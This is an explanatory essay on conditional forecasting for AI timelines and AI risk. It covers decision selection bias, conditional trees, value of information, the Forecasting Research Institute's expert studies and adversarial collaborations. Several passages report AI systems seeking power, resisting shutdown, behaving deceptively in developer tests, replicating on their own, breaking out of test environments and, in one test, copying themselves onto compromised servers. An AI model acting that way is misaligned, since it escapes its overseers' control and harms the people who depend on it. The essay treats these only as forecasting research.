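| | AGI is near | AGI is far |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is the real situation | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of a ban | 80% | 20% |
| AGI by 2032 with a ban | 50% | 5% |
| AGI by 2032 without a ban | 60% | 10% |

The ban makes AGI by 2032 less likely in both situations. Yet a forecaster who knows everything in the table except which column describes the real situation should give AGI by 2032 a 33 percent chance if there is a ban and 15 percent if there isn't, because a ban is itself a sign that AGI is near. If the government instead decided on the ban by coin toss, the forecaster should say 18.5 percent with a ban and 25 percent without.

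The 33 and 15 percent are the right numbers for a signpost, because Jonas has no say over the ban and only wants to know what to believe if it happens. But if the government explained that the ban came out of a dispute over tariffs, the ban would be weak evidence about how near AGI is, and 33 percent would be too high.

People who want to influence policy can't use the numbers so directly. Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*, reports forecasts from a two-day workshop on whether AI agents would improve themselves by rewriting the software around their language models. The participants gave this a 90 percent chance without restrictions on language models calling themselves, and 67 percent with them. Aldred concluded that anyone worried about self-improvement might achieve a lot by making the restrictions more likely. But a government that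 passed them would probably pass other safety measures too, which could account for part of the 23-point difference. Alternatively, the government might act only once the agents had become alarming, in which case the restrictions would lower the chance of self-improvement by more than 23 points. Aldred also warned that only five or six people, on average, had answered each question.

Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed using conditional markets to guide decisions, has known of the problem for a long time. Slides for the talk *Conditional Markets* list it as "decision selection bias". In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies to Dynomight that the bias arises only when somebody decides using information that came out after traders set the prices. To prevent this, organisers can let insiders trade, announce the timing of a decision just before it happens, or sometimes decide at random.

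Letting the prices make the decision does not remove the bias. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time, while coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. The organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 for heads and refunds all bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but a bet on coin B is more attractive because if other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price falls and the bettor gets a refund. When Bolton Bailey ran a version of this as an experiment, people bid B far above A. Hanson agrees that these prices are biased and attributes the bias to the order of events.

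Hanson's remedies could work for a company that wants to choose between two products. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that a random rule can give the best-looking option most of the probability, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen. Governments, however, are unlikely to set export controls by lottery or let intelligence officers bet on them. Dynomight wants more conditional markets anyway, provided people read them as sceptically as observational statistics.

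FutureSearch offers a separate tool for decisions, which forecasts each option's outcome under explicit assumptions about the intervention. This answers the right question, but the answer is hard to check. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that a conditional forecast can be correct for conditions that people can observe and wrong for counterfactual ones.

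### Unlikely branches

Forecasters earn nothing from a conditional question if its condition isn't met. If a war over Taiwan has a 5 percent chance, an hour spent improving a forecast conditional on that war has one-twentieth the expected reward of an hour spent on an ordinary question. Commercial platforms have little reason to make up the difference. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, suggests that there are ways to handle conditional and long-range questions, but platforms don't need to use them while sports bets are so profitable.

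People can still use the resulting numbers as evidence in an argument. A Manifold newsletter cited a conditional market on a Harris–Whitmer presidential ticket to show that Whitmer was a reasonable choice. In response to *How I learned to stop trusting prediction markets*, the newsletter's writer admitted that they had already believed in roughly those odds and that using the market as a justification was "sloppy".

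A forecaster still does best by giving her true probability on an unlikely branch, even though it will probably be annulled, as long as the forecasts don't influence the parent. But she has less reason to work that probability out. One remedy is to choose parents with roughly even odds, which keep about half the usual incentive on each branch, but this rules out wars and other rare events that could change a timeline most. Another is to multiply the rewards, so that a branch with a 5 percent chance pays twenty times as much. *Securities Based Decision Markets* describes scoring that gives forecasters the same expected payoff as separate markets on every option. But the organiser has to know each option's probability, and nobody knows the probability of a war. For such questions, it is probably simpler to pay a small panel of forecasters for their time.

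### Answers that come too late

Metaculus's question on weakly general AI can stay open until 2200. If a conditional pair has a child question that resolves that far away, its forecasters may not live to see their scores. Metaculus faced the same problem in its prize tournament *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020). Questions that would resolve after the judging did not count towards the rankings, even though the organisers thought they might be the most important ones. To encourage people to answer them, the organisers offered separate prizes for five essays on the long-term future of AI and promised to keep tracking everyone's performance.

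Organisers can run some checks before the outcomes are known. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, and applies the test to stock returns two, five and ten years away. The same test would work on Nadia's four numbers today, but bad guesses can pass it, as they can with Jonas's rule.

A self-resolving market is a more ambitious idea. It pays participants according to each other's forecasts, so it never needs the outcome. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that such a market can make participants truthful only if they share a common prior, meaning they would hold the same beliefs given the same information. Many people who disagree about AI timelines have read the same papers, so this assumption describes them poorly.

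### Making two people's models comparable

Conditional answers can be useful even if the child question never resolves, because they show which events a forecaster thinks matter to the outcome. Suppose Owen accepts Nadia's branches of 45 and 20 percent but gives the shop only a 10 percent chance of succeeding. His forecast for AGI by 2030 is then 22.5 percent, compared with her 30. They disagree only about the shop, so they will agree once it succeeds or fails. Petra also says 30 percent, but she would say 30 whatever happened to the shop, so she and Nadia would be 15 points apart if it succeeded.

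Molly proposes questioning experts this way because they often know a great deal that they can't express as probabilities, while good generalist forecasters know less but express it better. Molly points out that farmers understand crops but don't seem to beat traders at crop futures. Once an expert has answered for one related event, the questioner asks what those answers are based on. Another person can then put their own probabilities into the expert's structure to see what forecast results, or borrow an event they hadn't considered.

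A fixed list of questions makes this comparison harder, because people divide up the world differently. Two of Molly's imaginary forecasters consider how institutions would handle two crises. One thinks a general "institutional competence" determines how both are handled, so the second question adds almost nothing, while the other considers them separate problems. Molly suggests that each forecast on the other's questions, and that they then discuss whether they disagree about the probabilities, the weights or the connections between events.

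*Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes a similar exercise using whole stories. Participants wrote five-stage accounts of the path to artificial superintelligence, then met in groups of three and considered what their own median date would be if another person's story came true up to a given stage. Even participants who thought a story absurd had to say at which stage they would start to believe it. Adding more events and branches to such answers produces conditional trees, like those McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues built in *Conditional Trees* from interviews with AI experts and superforecasters.

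## Conditional trees and the measurement of informativeness

The example of Nadia's online shop has one event with two branches. A conditional tree adds later events, each with a separate estimated probability for every combination of earlier outcomes. It is a simplified Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain events in which each event's probability depends on the outcomes of the events that feed into it.

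Suppose Nadia adds a second event, that a company with a hundred office workers hands all their work to AI agents by the end of 2030. She gives this a 50 percent chance if the shop succeeds and 20 percent if it fails. Her ultimate question is whether AGI will arrive by 2035, and she has put the chance of that at 49 percent.

| Shop by 2027 | Office by 2030 | Chance of this path | AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
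| Succeeds | Yes | 20% | 85% |
| Succeeds | No | 20% | 55% |
| Fails | Yes | 12% | 67% |
| Fails | No | 48% | 27% |

The averaging check must hold at every fork. After the shop succeeds, Nadia's probability should be 70 percent, halfway between 85 and 55, and the four paths together must average 49.

A tree with two events has four paths, but one with ten has 1,024, so nobody fills in a large tree completely. McCaslin and colleagues kept theirs manageable by following a single path in each interview and describing each link with one multiplier. In their illustration, learning that somebody is vaccinated halves the probability that they catch a disease, and then learning that they were exposed to it multiplies that probability by 3.5. They did not require the links to be causal.

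### The interview

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method between May 2022 and October 2023. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. Each interview took about an hour and usually went as follows.

1. The interviewee gives a probability for the ultimate question and describes the main forces behind it.
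2. They brainstorm events that could happen by a first date, such as 2030, and that would raise that probability a lot. Each event has to be at least 10 percent likely in their judgment.
3. They choose the best event, or join several with "and" or "or".
4. They give a new probability for the ultimate question, assuming that the event has happened.
5. They repeat the exercise for a second date and then a third.

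People who started with a very high probability of extinction looked for events that would lower it instead. The interviewers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions. Even with the 10 percent threshold, interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events. The interviewers regretted not asking for the probability of each chosen event, which is needed to calculate how informative the event is.

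A separate team turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions, though some never received full resolution criteria. One expert had imagined AI taking away many people's control over their own lives, as a blacklist does, followed by a weak response. The finished question leaves out the response. It resolves yes if AI systems do any of five things in some country by 2030, such as keeping 1 percent of the population from their money for a year.

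That omission may matter. When the Forecasting Research Institute published a summary, Aldred asked why experts thought such an event would make extinction more likely, since it might also frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that those experts might not expect society to respond well to this kind of harm. In a separate project, a similar group thought that AI disasters with many deaths would lower the risk of extinction.

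### Value of information

McCaslin and colleagues needed a score to compare a likely event that changes a belief slightly with an unlikely one that changes it a lot. They used the value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to a signpost to reduce their uncertainty about the ultimate question. A likelihood ratio wouldn't work because it doesn't account for how probable the event is.

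The calculation starts with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far an updated belief is from the present one. If p is the present probability of the ultimate question and p′ is the updated one, the divergence in bits is

KL = p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

It is zero if the belief stays the same. If the updated belief is correct, it is also the average number of points somebody would gain by forecasting p′ instead of p, under a rule that scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Before the signpost resolves, nobody knows which update will follow, so the value of information is the average over both. With q as the chance of a yes,

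value of information = q × KL after a yes + (1 − q) × KL after a no

The same number comes from a second route. The entropy of a yes-or-no question measures how uncertain somebody is about it:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at 50 percent and falls to zero at 0 or 100 percent. The value of information equals the present entropy minus the average entropy after the signpost resolves, which statisticians call mutual information. This equality holds because the divergence can be rewritten as −p′ log₂ p − (1 − p′) log₂(1 − p) − H(p′). Since p′ averages to p, as the averaging check requires, the first two terms average to H(p).

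No signpost can be worth more than the entropy H(p), the value of learning the answer to the ultimate question. Dividing a signpost's value by H(p) therefore gives its percentage of the maximum, or the share of the uncertainty it is expected to resolve. McCaslin and colleagues needed this step because H(p) is tiny for someone who gives extinction one chance in a million, so every question would otherwise score close to zero for that person.

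The first case in the table below is Christiano's rule for the Olympiad, where a gold medal had an 8 percent chance and would have raised the probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent. The second is an imaginary event with the same likelihood ratio of 2 but a 50 percent chance of happening. For example, it might have an 80 percent chance if transformative AI arrives by 2040 and a 40 percent chance if it doesn't.

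| | Olympiad gold | Even-chance event |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 8% | 50% |
| Belief after a yes | 40% | 40% |
| Belief after a no | 23.7% | 10% |
| Divergence after a yes | 0.078 bits | 0.078 bits |
| Divergence after a no | 0.0007 bits | 0.105 bits |
| Value of information | 0.0069 bits | 0.091 bits |
| Share of the 0.811 bits of entropy | 0.8% | 11% |

Christiano would learn the same amount from a yes in both cases, but the even-chance event is about thirteen times as informative because a yes is more likely and a no would also be strong evidence. The score measures how much someone expected to learn beforehand, so the gold could still be important once it happened, despite its low score.

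The scores of overlapping signposts can't simply be added together. In Nadia's tree, the shop alone resolves about 9 percent of her uncertainty about AGI by 2035, and the office alone resolves about 12 percent. Together they resolve 17 percent rather than 21.

The score also doesn't measure the direction in which an event changes a forecast. Two people can both find an event highly informative and revise their forecasts in opposite directions, so McCaslin and colleagues defined a separate "value of discrimination" for events that should bring two people's forecasts closer together.

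### What the study found

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, giving judgments that helped the organisers cut down the list. They later spent around twenty minutes per question on 13 of the new questions and ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, although one skipped the survey that contained most of those ten. Eleven experts answered a few questions each.

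On average, the superforecasters gave extinction from AI a 0.25 percent chance, and the experts gave it a 16.8 percent chance. The table gives the average percentage of the maximum for some of the questions. In the fifth row, an aligned system is one that pursues what its developers intend.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the response barely reduces the risk | 6.34% | not asked |
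| AI cuts many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system by 2050 because it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| There is no aligned AGI by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it can align superintelligence (platform) | 0.28% | not asked |
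| Machines match human intelligence by 2040 (platform) | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| A language model beats a top chess grandmaster by 2028 (platform) | 0.00% | not asked |

The best new question resolved 6.34 percent of the uncertainty by the superforecasters' ratings, compared with 0.28 percent for the best platform question. Nine of the 13 new questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions due by about 2030, the new ones were on average nine times more informative (p = .025). The gap was a little wider for later dates but not statistically significant.

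McCaslin and colleagues don't blame the platforms for this, since people there mostly choose questions that interest them for their own sake. Of the top five questions on Metaculus in July 2024, they thought only one, about when an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, was interesting mainly as an indicator of something more important.

Seven superforecasters also filled in a complete tree with sixteen paths, made from four of the top questions. If all four bad events happened, they would consider extinction 10.7 times as likely as they did at the time, and if none happened, 0.3 times as likely. Between the main survey and this one, two of them had roughly quadrupled their overall probability of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that news from the intervening months or thinking through the scenarios may have caused this.

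### How far to trust the scores

A single answer produced most of the 3.55 percent for the question about AI cutting people off. One superforecaster gave the event a 0.5 percent chance and would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. Half of that person's 0.1 percent depended on this event (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), so the question scored 25 percent of the maximum. Without that answer, the question's average would fall to about half a percent, and the average for all the new near-term questions would fall from about 1.2 to 0.8 percent, still well above the platform questions' average of about 0.12 percent. McCaslin and colleagues kept the answer because an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger population.

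The comparison also favours the new questions because the organisers chose most of the 13 for doing well in the first round, but chose the platform questions for their popularity. As a check, they drew two of the new questions at random from the bottom half of the list. Those two scored 0.26 and 0.02 percent with the superforecasters, much like the platform questions. The interviews seem to have produced some informative questions and many ordinary ones, so a filter is needed to find the good ones.

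The one-minute filter worked poorly. For the near-term questions, the correlation between quick and careful scores from the same people was only 0.03. In the first round, every superforecaster who answered the question about deep-learning revenue rated it worthless, yet it came second among the near-term questions when they took more time. Even in the careful round, no difference between two individual questions was statistically significant. The study therefore supports the claim that the new near-term questions beat the platform questions as a group, but not any particular ranking among them.

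Superforecasters found the task hard too. Their first answers often implied that extinction together with the event was more probable than extinction overall, and the survey had to prompt them to revise. There is also little evidence on whether people can make accurate forecasts over several decades or accurate conditional forecasts.

The method required more than twenty hours of interviews and a team of question writers. Experts enjoyed being interviewed but were much less willing to rate questions afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each produce only one or two finished questions.

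### Using the method on AI timelines

No published study seems to have run the whole procedure with an AI timeline as the ultimate question. The interview needs almost no change, since "AGI by 2035" can replace "extinction by 2100", but the choice of dates matters more. McCaslin and colleagues started with 2030, 2050 and 2070. They found that these dates did not suit people who expected advanced AI soon, since a signpost in 2050 is of little use to someone who expects AGI in 2031, so they let interviewees choose their own.

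The formula carries over too, but a timeline covers many dates, and measuring a signpost against a single yes-or-no question can understate how informative it is. Suppose Owen puts a 30 percent chance on AGI arriving before 2035, 30 percent on between 2035 and 2050, and 40 percent on later or never. A signpost with even odds would change the first two figures to 45 and 15 after a yes, or 15 and 45 after a no. Its value for the question "AGI by 2050" is zero, because Owen's answer is 60 percent either way. Over the three periods, though, it resolves about 7 percent of his uncertainty.

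The scores do not carry over to timelines. Almost half of the topic labels the researchers gave platform questions were for AI capabilities or investment. A superforecaster may learn little about extinction from news on those topics but a great deal about when AGI will come, so the platforms would probably do better in a study of timelines. The experts already gave the question of machines matching human intelligence by 2040 a score of 4.19 percent, well above most of the new questions.

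One result suggests how safety and timelines get mixed up. Assuming that no aligned AGI would exist by 2070 made the experts more worried and the superforecasters less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. If so, they were treating a question about safety as a signpost for timelines.

### The questions since 2024

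The first of the 75 questions is due in 2026 and resolves yes if at least two of three conditions are met: AI systems have written, on their own, three academic review articles published in journals with above-median impact; three apps written solely by AI are in commercial use; or more than 70 percent of leading mechanical engineers say in a survey that they could not do their current research without AI. The apps surely exist by now. But nobody seems to have run the survey, and journals generally require a human author, so a strict judge would have trouble finding that another condition is met.

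Another event, involving deceptive AI and with a deadline of 2030, has arguably happened already. One of the three ways to satisfy the question is for a leading developer to report publicly that one of its most advanced systems engaged in deceptive behaviour, and developers have published several such findings from their own tests. The superforecasters gave the event a 32 percent chance and the experts 66 percent. But neither group is likely to have had a routine safety test in mind, since the expert who suggested the event was thinking of harm done by a system already in use.

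Neither question has an official answer, because the organisers put only a few of the 75 on public platforms. Another can't resolve as written because it requires a survey of an institute that has closed. McCaslin and colleagues posted the ultimate question on Metaculus with four of the best indicators and a conditional pair for each. Manifold has similar questions.

Public forecasters have been more confident than the study's participants that developers will shut down a power-seeking AI before 2050. The study's superforecasters put the chance at 38 percent and its experts at 54 percent. Twelve people on Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* gave 70 percent in 2024, and traders on Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* gave 66 percent in 2025. The public version of the best-scoring question measures a different probability from the original. In Metaculus'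 *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), forecasters assume the disaster happens and give an inadequate response a 69 percent chance, whereas the superforecasters gave a 6 percent chance that the disaster and an inadequate response would both happen.

The public conditional forecasts are too thinly traded to use. In May 2026, prices on Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* put the chance of extinction at 45 percent if a power-seeking AI is shut down and 13 percent if not, so the overall probability had to be at least 13 percent. Prices in the same market put it at 13 percent if deep-learning revenue keeps doubling and 5 percent if not, so the overall probability could be at most 13 percent. At Manifold's 2025 price for a shutdown, the first pair implies about 34 percent, which is above that maximum. Hardly anyone trades in this market, so nobody has corrected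 the contradiction.

### Language models as question writers

McCaslin and colleagues hoped that language models could do some of the work. Models can generate many questions, but most systems check them for qualities other than informativeness. For example, a prompt in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a good question as one that has "high entropy" and whose forecast should change with more research. A question about next year's rainfall in Lisbon could meet both criteria without being informative about AI.

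*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from the Forecasting Research Institute, scored models on informativeness instead. The researchers gave eight models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each one, a model had to propose a crux, meaning a question whose answer would move people's views on the larger question. The crux had to be settled within a given 30-day period. Another model worked out when the crux had resolved, and the researchers compared the average market price in the 24 hours before that time with the average in the 24 hours after.

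They couldn't see how the price would have moved if a crux had resolved the other way, so they couldn't calculate the value of information for any single crux. But the value of information is an expected divergence, so they could estimate its average by averaging the observed divergences over many cruxes. A crux too vague to resolve scored zero.

The strongest model averaged 0.016 bits. Picking a moment at random and measuring the price change around it gave 0.007 bits, since prices move for many reasons. Christiano could expect to learn about as much as that from the Olympiad. The weaker models were statistically indistinguishable from the random baseline. Newer models may do better, because scores correlated strongly with general ability (0.90). But success on these questions may not extend to AI timelines, because no market price shows within a day how much an event should change a forecast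 for 2040.

In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify in advance what their forecasts depend on. They asked models to name the cruxes of a question, then had a model forecast the same question many times and looked for the factual points on which the forecasts differed. The questions covered 59 college basketball games and 15 Metaculus events. The cruxes named in advance matched these points less often than randomly shuffled cruxes did. For one basketball game, the model predicted that free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts differed over points such as how many turnovers one team had forced in an earlier game. Comparing many forecasts identified the cruxes more reliably but took much more computing.

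An expert in a conditional-tree interview is also naming cruxes in advance. People may be better than these models at predicting what will change their minds, but McCaslin and colleagues could not check this because none of their questions had resolved. They suggest asking the participants again for their probability of extinction once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether the events the participants chose changed their forecasts as much as they had predicted.

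## Cruxes found through adversarial collaboration

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed their experts one at a time, whereas in an adversarial collaboration people who disagree look for the decisive questions together. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes the method as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. Each side has to state the other's position fairly, and both agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. A neutral umpire often takes part.

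In adversarial collaborations, forecasters look for cruxes. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the ultimate question or narrow a disagreement between two people.

### Value of discrimination

A question's value of discrimination is how much two people disagree now minus how much they expect to disagree once they know the answer. Nadia, for example, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 30 percent, or 45 percent if the online shop succeeded and 20 percent if it failed. Owen disagreed with her only about the shop's chance of success, and Petra would have stayed at 30 percent either way. Lena, a fourth forecaster, started at 60 percent and would have moved to 75 percent after a success and 50 percent after a failure. Petra and Lena both accepted Nadia's estimate of a 40 percent chance that the shop would succeed.

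| Nadia's gap with | Now | If the shop succeeds | If it fails | Expected gap | Value of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | 7.5 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Lena | 30 points | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Petra | 0 points | 15 | 10 | 12 | −12 |

Nadia and Lena would both learn a lot from the shop but still be 30 points apart. Nadia and Petra agree today but would end up disagreeing. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls a question with a positive value a convergent crux and one with a negative value a divergent crux.

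Two people can expect an event to bring their beliefs closer only if they disagree about how likely it is, as Nadia and Owen do. If they give it the same probability, the averaging check uses the same weights for both, so the gap between their future beliefs must be, on average, at least as large as today's.

For pairs like Nadia and Owen, Rosenberg and colleagues weight the two outcomes by a compromise between the two people's probabilities, the geometric mean of their odds. They measure disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a logarithmic measure on which the difference between 0.1 and 1 percent matters far more than the difference between 15 and 16 percent.

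### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts failed to persuade each other about the risk of human extinction. Some readers suspected that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other's arguments, so the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023 and published the results in March 2024. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover.

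Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The two groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the pair summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

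The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. They then wrote four more careful questions, which took about an hour. Participants gave the probability of each event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The organisers then used the averaging check to work out the probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

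Views hardly moved, with the sceptics' median forecast going from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited how governments and the public responded to AI risk after GPT-4's release, rather than the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could list the other's best arguments much as that group did. For instance, both named the difficulty of killing everyone as a leading reason for doubt.

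A journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates". According to Longterm Wiki's catalogue entry *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, its subtitle refers to exploring the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, while the original report explored its "potential and pitfalls".

### The best crux

The strongest convergent crux is whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for replicating on their own, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation when operating "in the wild". Two versions of this question were the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the pair they call Blake and Yael, for whom it closed the median share of the disagreement.

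| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, present forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the evaluators report the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The 22.7-point gap is between two people, not an average over all the pairs. Rosenberg and colleagues expect it to shrink by 1.2 points, or about 5 percent, when the question resolves. Weighting the last two gaps by the pair's compromise probability of 22 percent gives a reduction of only 1.0 points. The 5 percent is correct on the logarithmic scale, but the report seems to have applied it to the gap in points.

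If the evaluators reported the finding, Blake and Yael would disagree more than they do now. We expect the gap to narrow because 2030 will more likely pass without a finding, which would make Yael worry less. The gap would still average 22.7 points by Yael's probabilities, because Blake barely reacts to either answer. It would average 20.9 points by Blake's probabilities.

The concerned participants disagreed about which way the finding should shift their views. Some thought it would bring dangerous AI closer. Others thought that catching such abilities by 2030 would show that evaluations work and might prompt governments to act. One, Riley, expected both effects and could not say which was larger. Much of this ambiguity would go away if the ultimate question were about a timeline, because good evaluations and new laws make a capable model less dangerous but not less capable.

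As of late 2026, no organisation seems to have declared the crux resolved, although evidence on parts of it has accumulated. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on the steps that replication requires, such as obtaining money and computing power. They concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but could do many of the steps and were improving rapidly. In later tests, an agent broke into deliberately vulnerable servers and left working copies of itself in four countries. METR's *June 2026 progress report* grades incidents by how far agents knowingly exceeded their instructions, for example by breaking out of a test environment or acquiring resources they weren't meant to have. The crux resolves as yes only if a suitable group concludes that models have all three abilities in the wild. James, a sceptic, pointed out that even then they might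 have them "only barely".

### Questions that moved one side or neither

Most participants could name something that would change their minds. For the median concerned participant, the best question resolved about 5 percent of their uncertainty, and for the median sceptic, about 10 percent. The sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power, while the concerned group cared most about progress in alignment.

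Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not have changed their own estimates at all, so it was also the most divergent crux in the study. Such a question makes an awkward signpost because forecasters would still need to know what would change the researchers' minds.

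Some events that often come up in arguments about timelines made poor cruxes. The median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate of the risk if the United States economy grew by an average of 4 percent a year until 2030, or if AI systems wrote published review articles and top-ten apps on their own. The groups disagreed more about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43 percent and the sceptics' was 2 percent. That gap made the question a promising candidate for a convergent crux, but participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten would have become more worried about catastrophe, eight less worried, and four neither. Some took it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. Such growth would be far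 better evidence about timelines, but it is so close to the definition of transformative AI that it would hardly be an early sign.

### Why the cruxes closed so little of the gap

The disagreement may simply be about the long run. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned group). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances of a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics. The sceptics expected a long delay between AI being able to do most cognitive work and AI becoming the main force shaping the future, because the last few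 tasks would still need people and because robotics and adoption would progress slowly. Little of that delay could be observed by 2030.

The date of 2450 deserves some caution because participants who expected the same future would give different dates if they disagreed about what counts as displacing humans. In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), Ryan Greenblatt asked whether humans would count as displaced if they deferred to AI advisers that really served their interests, or if they gradually became AIs themselves.

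Badly chosen cruxes could also explain the result. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. One question was meant to capture this by asking for four peer-reviewed demonstrations, but it scored zero with the median participant in both groups. Wesley, a concerned participant, said the forecast depended so much on who was judging that it was "essentially meaningless". The METR question is on a similar topic and did much better, so wording matters. The organisers also never asked how people would react if several surprising events happened together. But Jhrosenberg and colleagues doubt that any single question could close a gap this large, because people who knew of such a question would already disagree less.

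The groups may instead hold such different assumptions that no near-term event would change them. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after more intelligent ones arrived, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. These assumptions can also affect how participants interpret a resolution. A concerned participant who was told that an AI had resisted being shut down might imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine a result that only technically met the criteria.

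The sceptics' own forecasts are evidence against the strongest version of this explanation. If METR reported the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent. They expected to learn little from the question because they gave that report only a 1 percent chance. Someone at 0.1 percent can't coherently think such an increase likely, because their current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. This allows at most a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 1 percent.

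The long-run explanation seems the best supported of the three, particularly since experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had often agreed about near-term AI. We can't expect an event to bring the two sides together if both gave it the same odds. Scientists who try adversarial collaboration on their own theories also often get modest results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done this and found that about 34 percent reported some change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave answers too complicated to classify.

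### Opposed authors on AI timelines

The closest equivalent for timelines began in July 2025 at a workshop of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The attendees included an author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people, and an author of *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. They spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none.

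*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay in Asterisk, sets out what the two sides agree on. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans. In late 2025 the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than their April estimates. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, do not expect it any time soon, and think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The essay also shows how each side would treat several possible events.

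| Event | Authors of *AI 2027* | Authors of *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Possible; some tests of AI research skills are important evidence | Possible, but weak evidence that AI can do the corresponding jobs |
| AI still can't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029 | No great surprise | No great surprise |
| AI automates AI research and so improves itself | Progress accelerates dramatically | Their view is more likely to be wrong |
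| Companies develop and deploy strong AGI within ten years | More likely than not | Their view has failed or is no longer useful |

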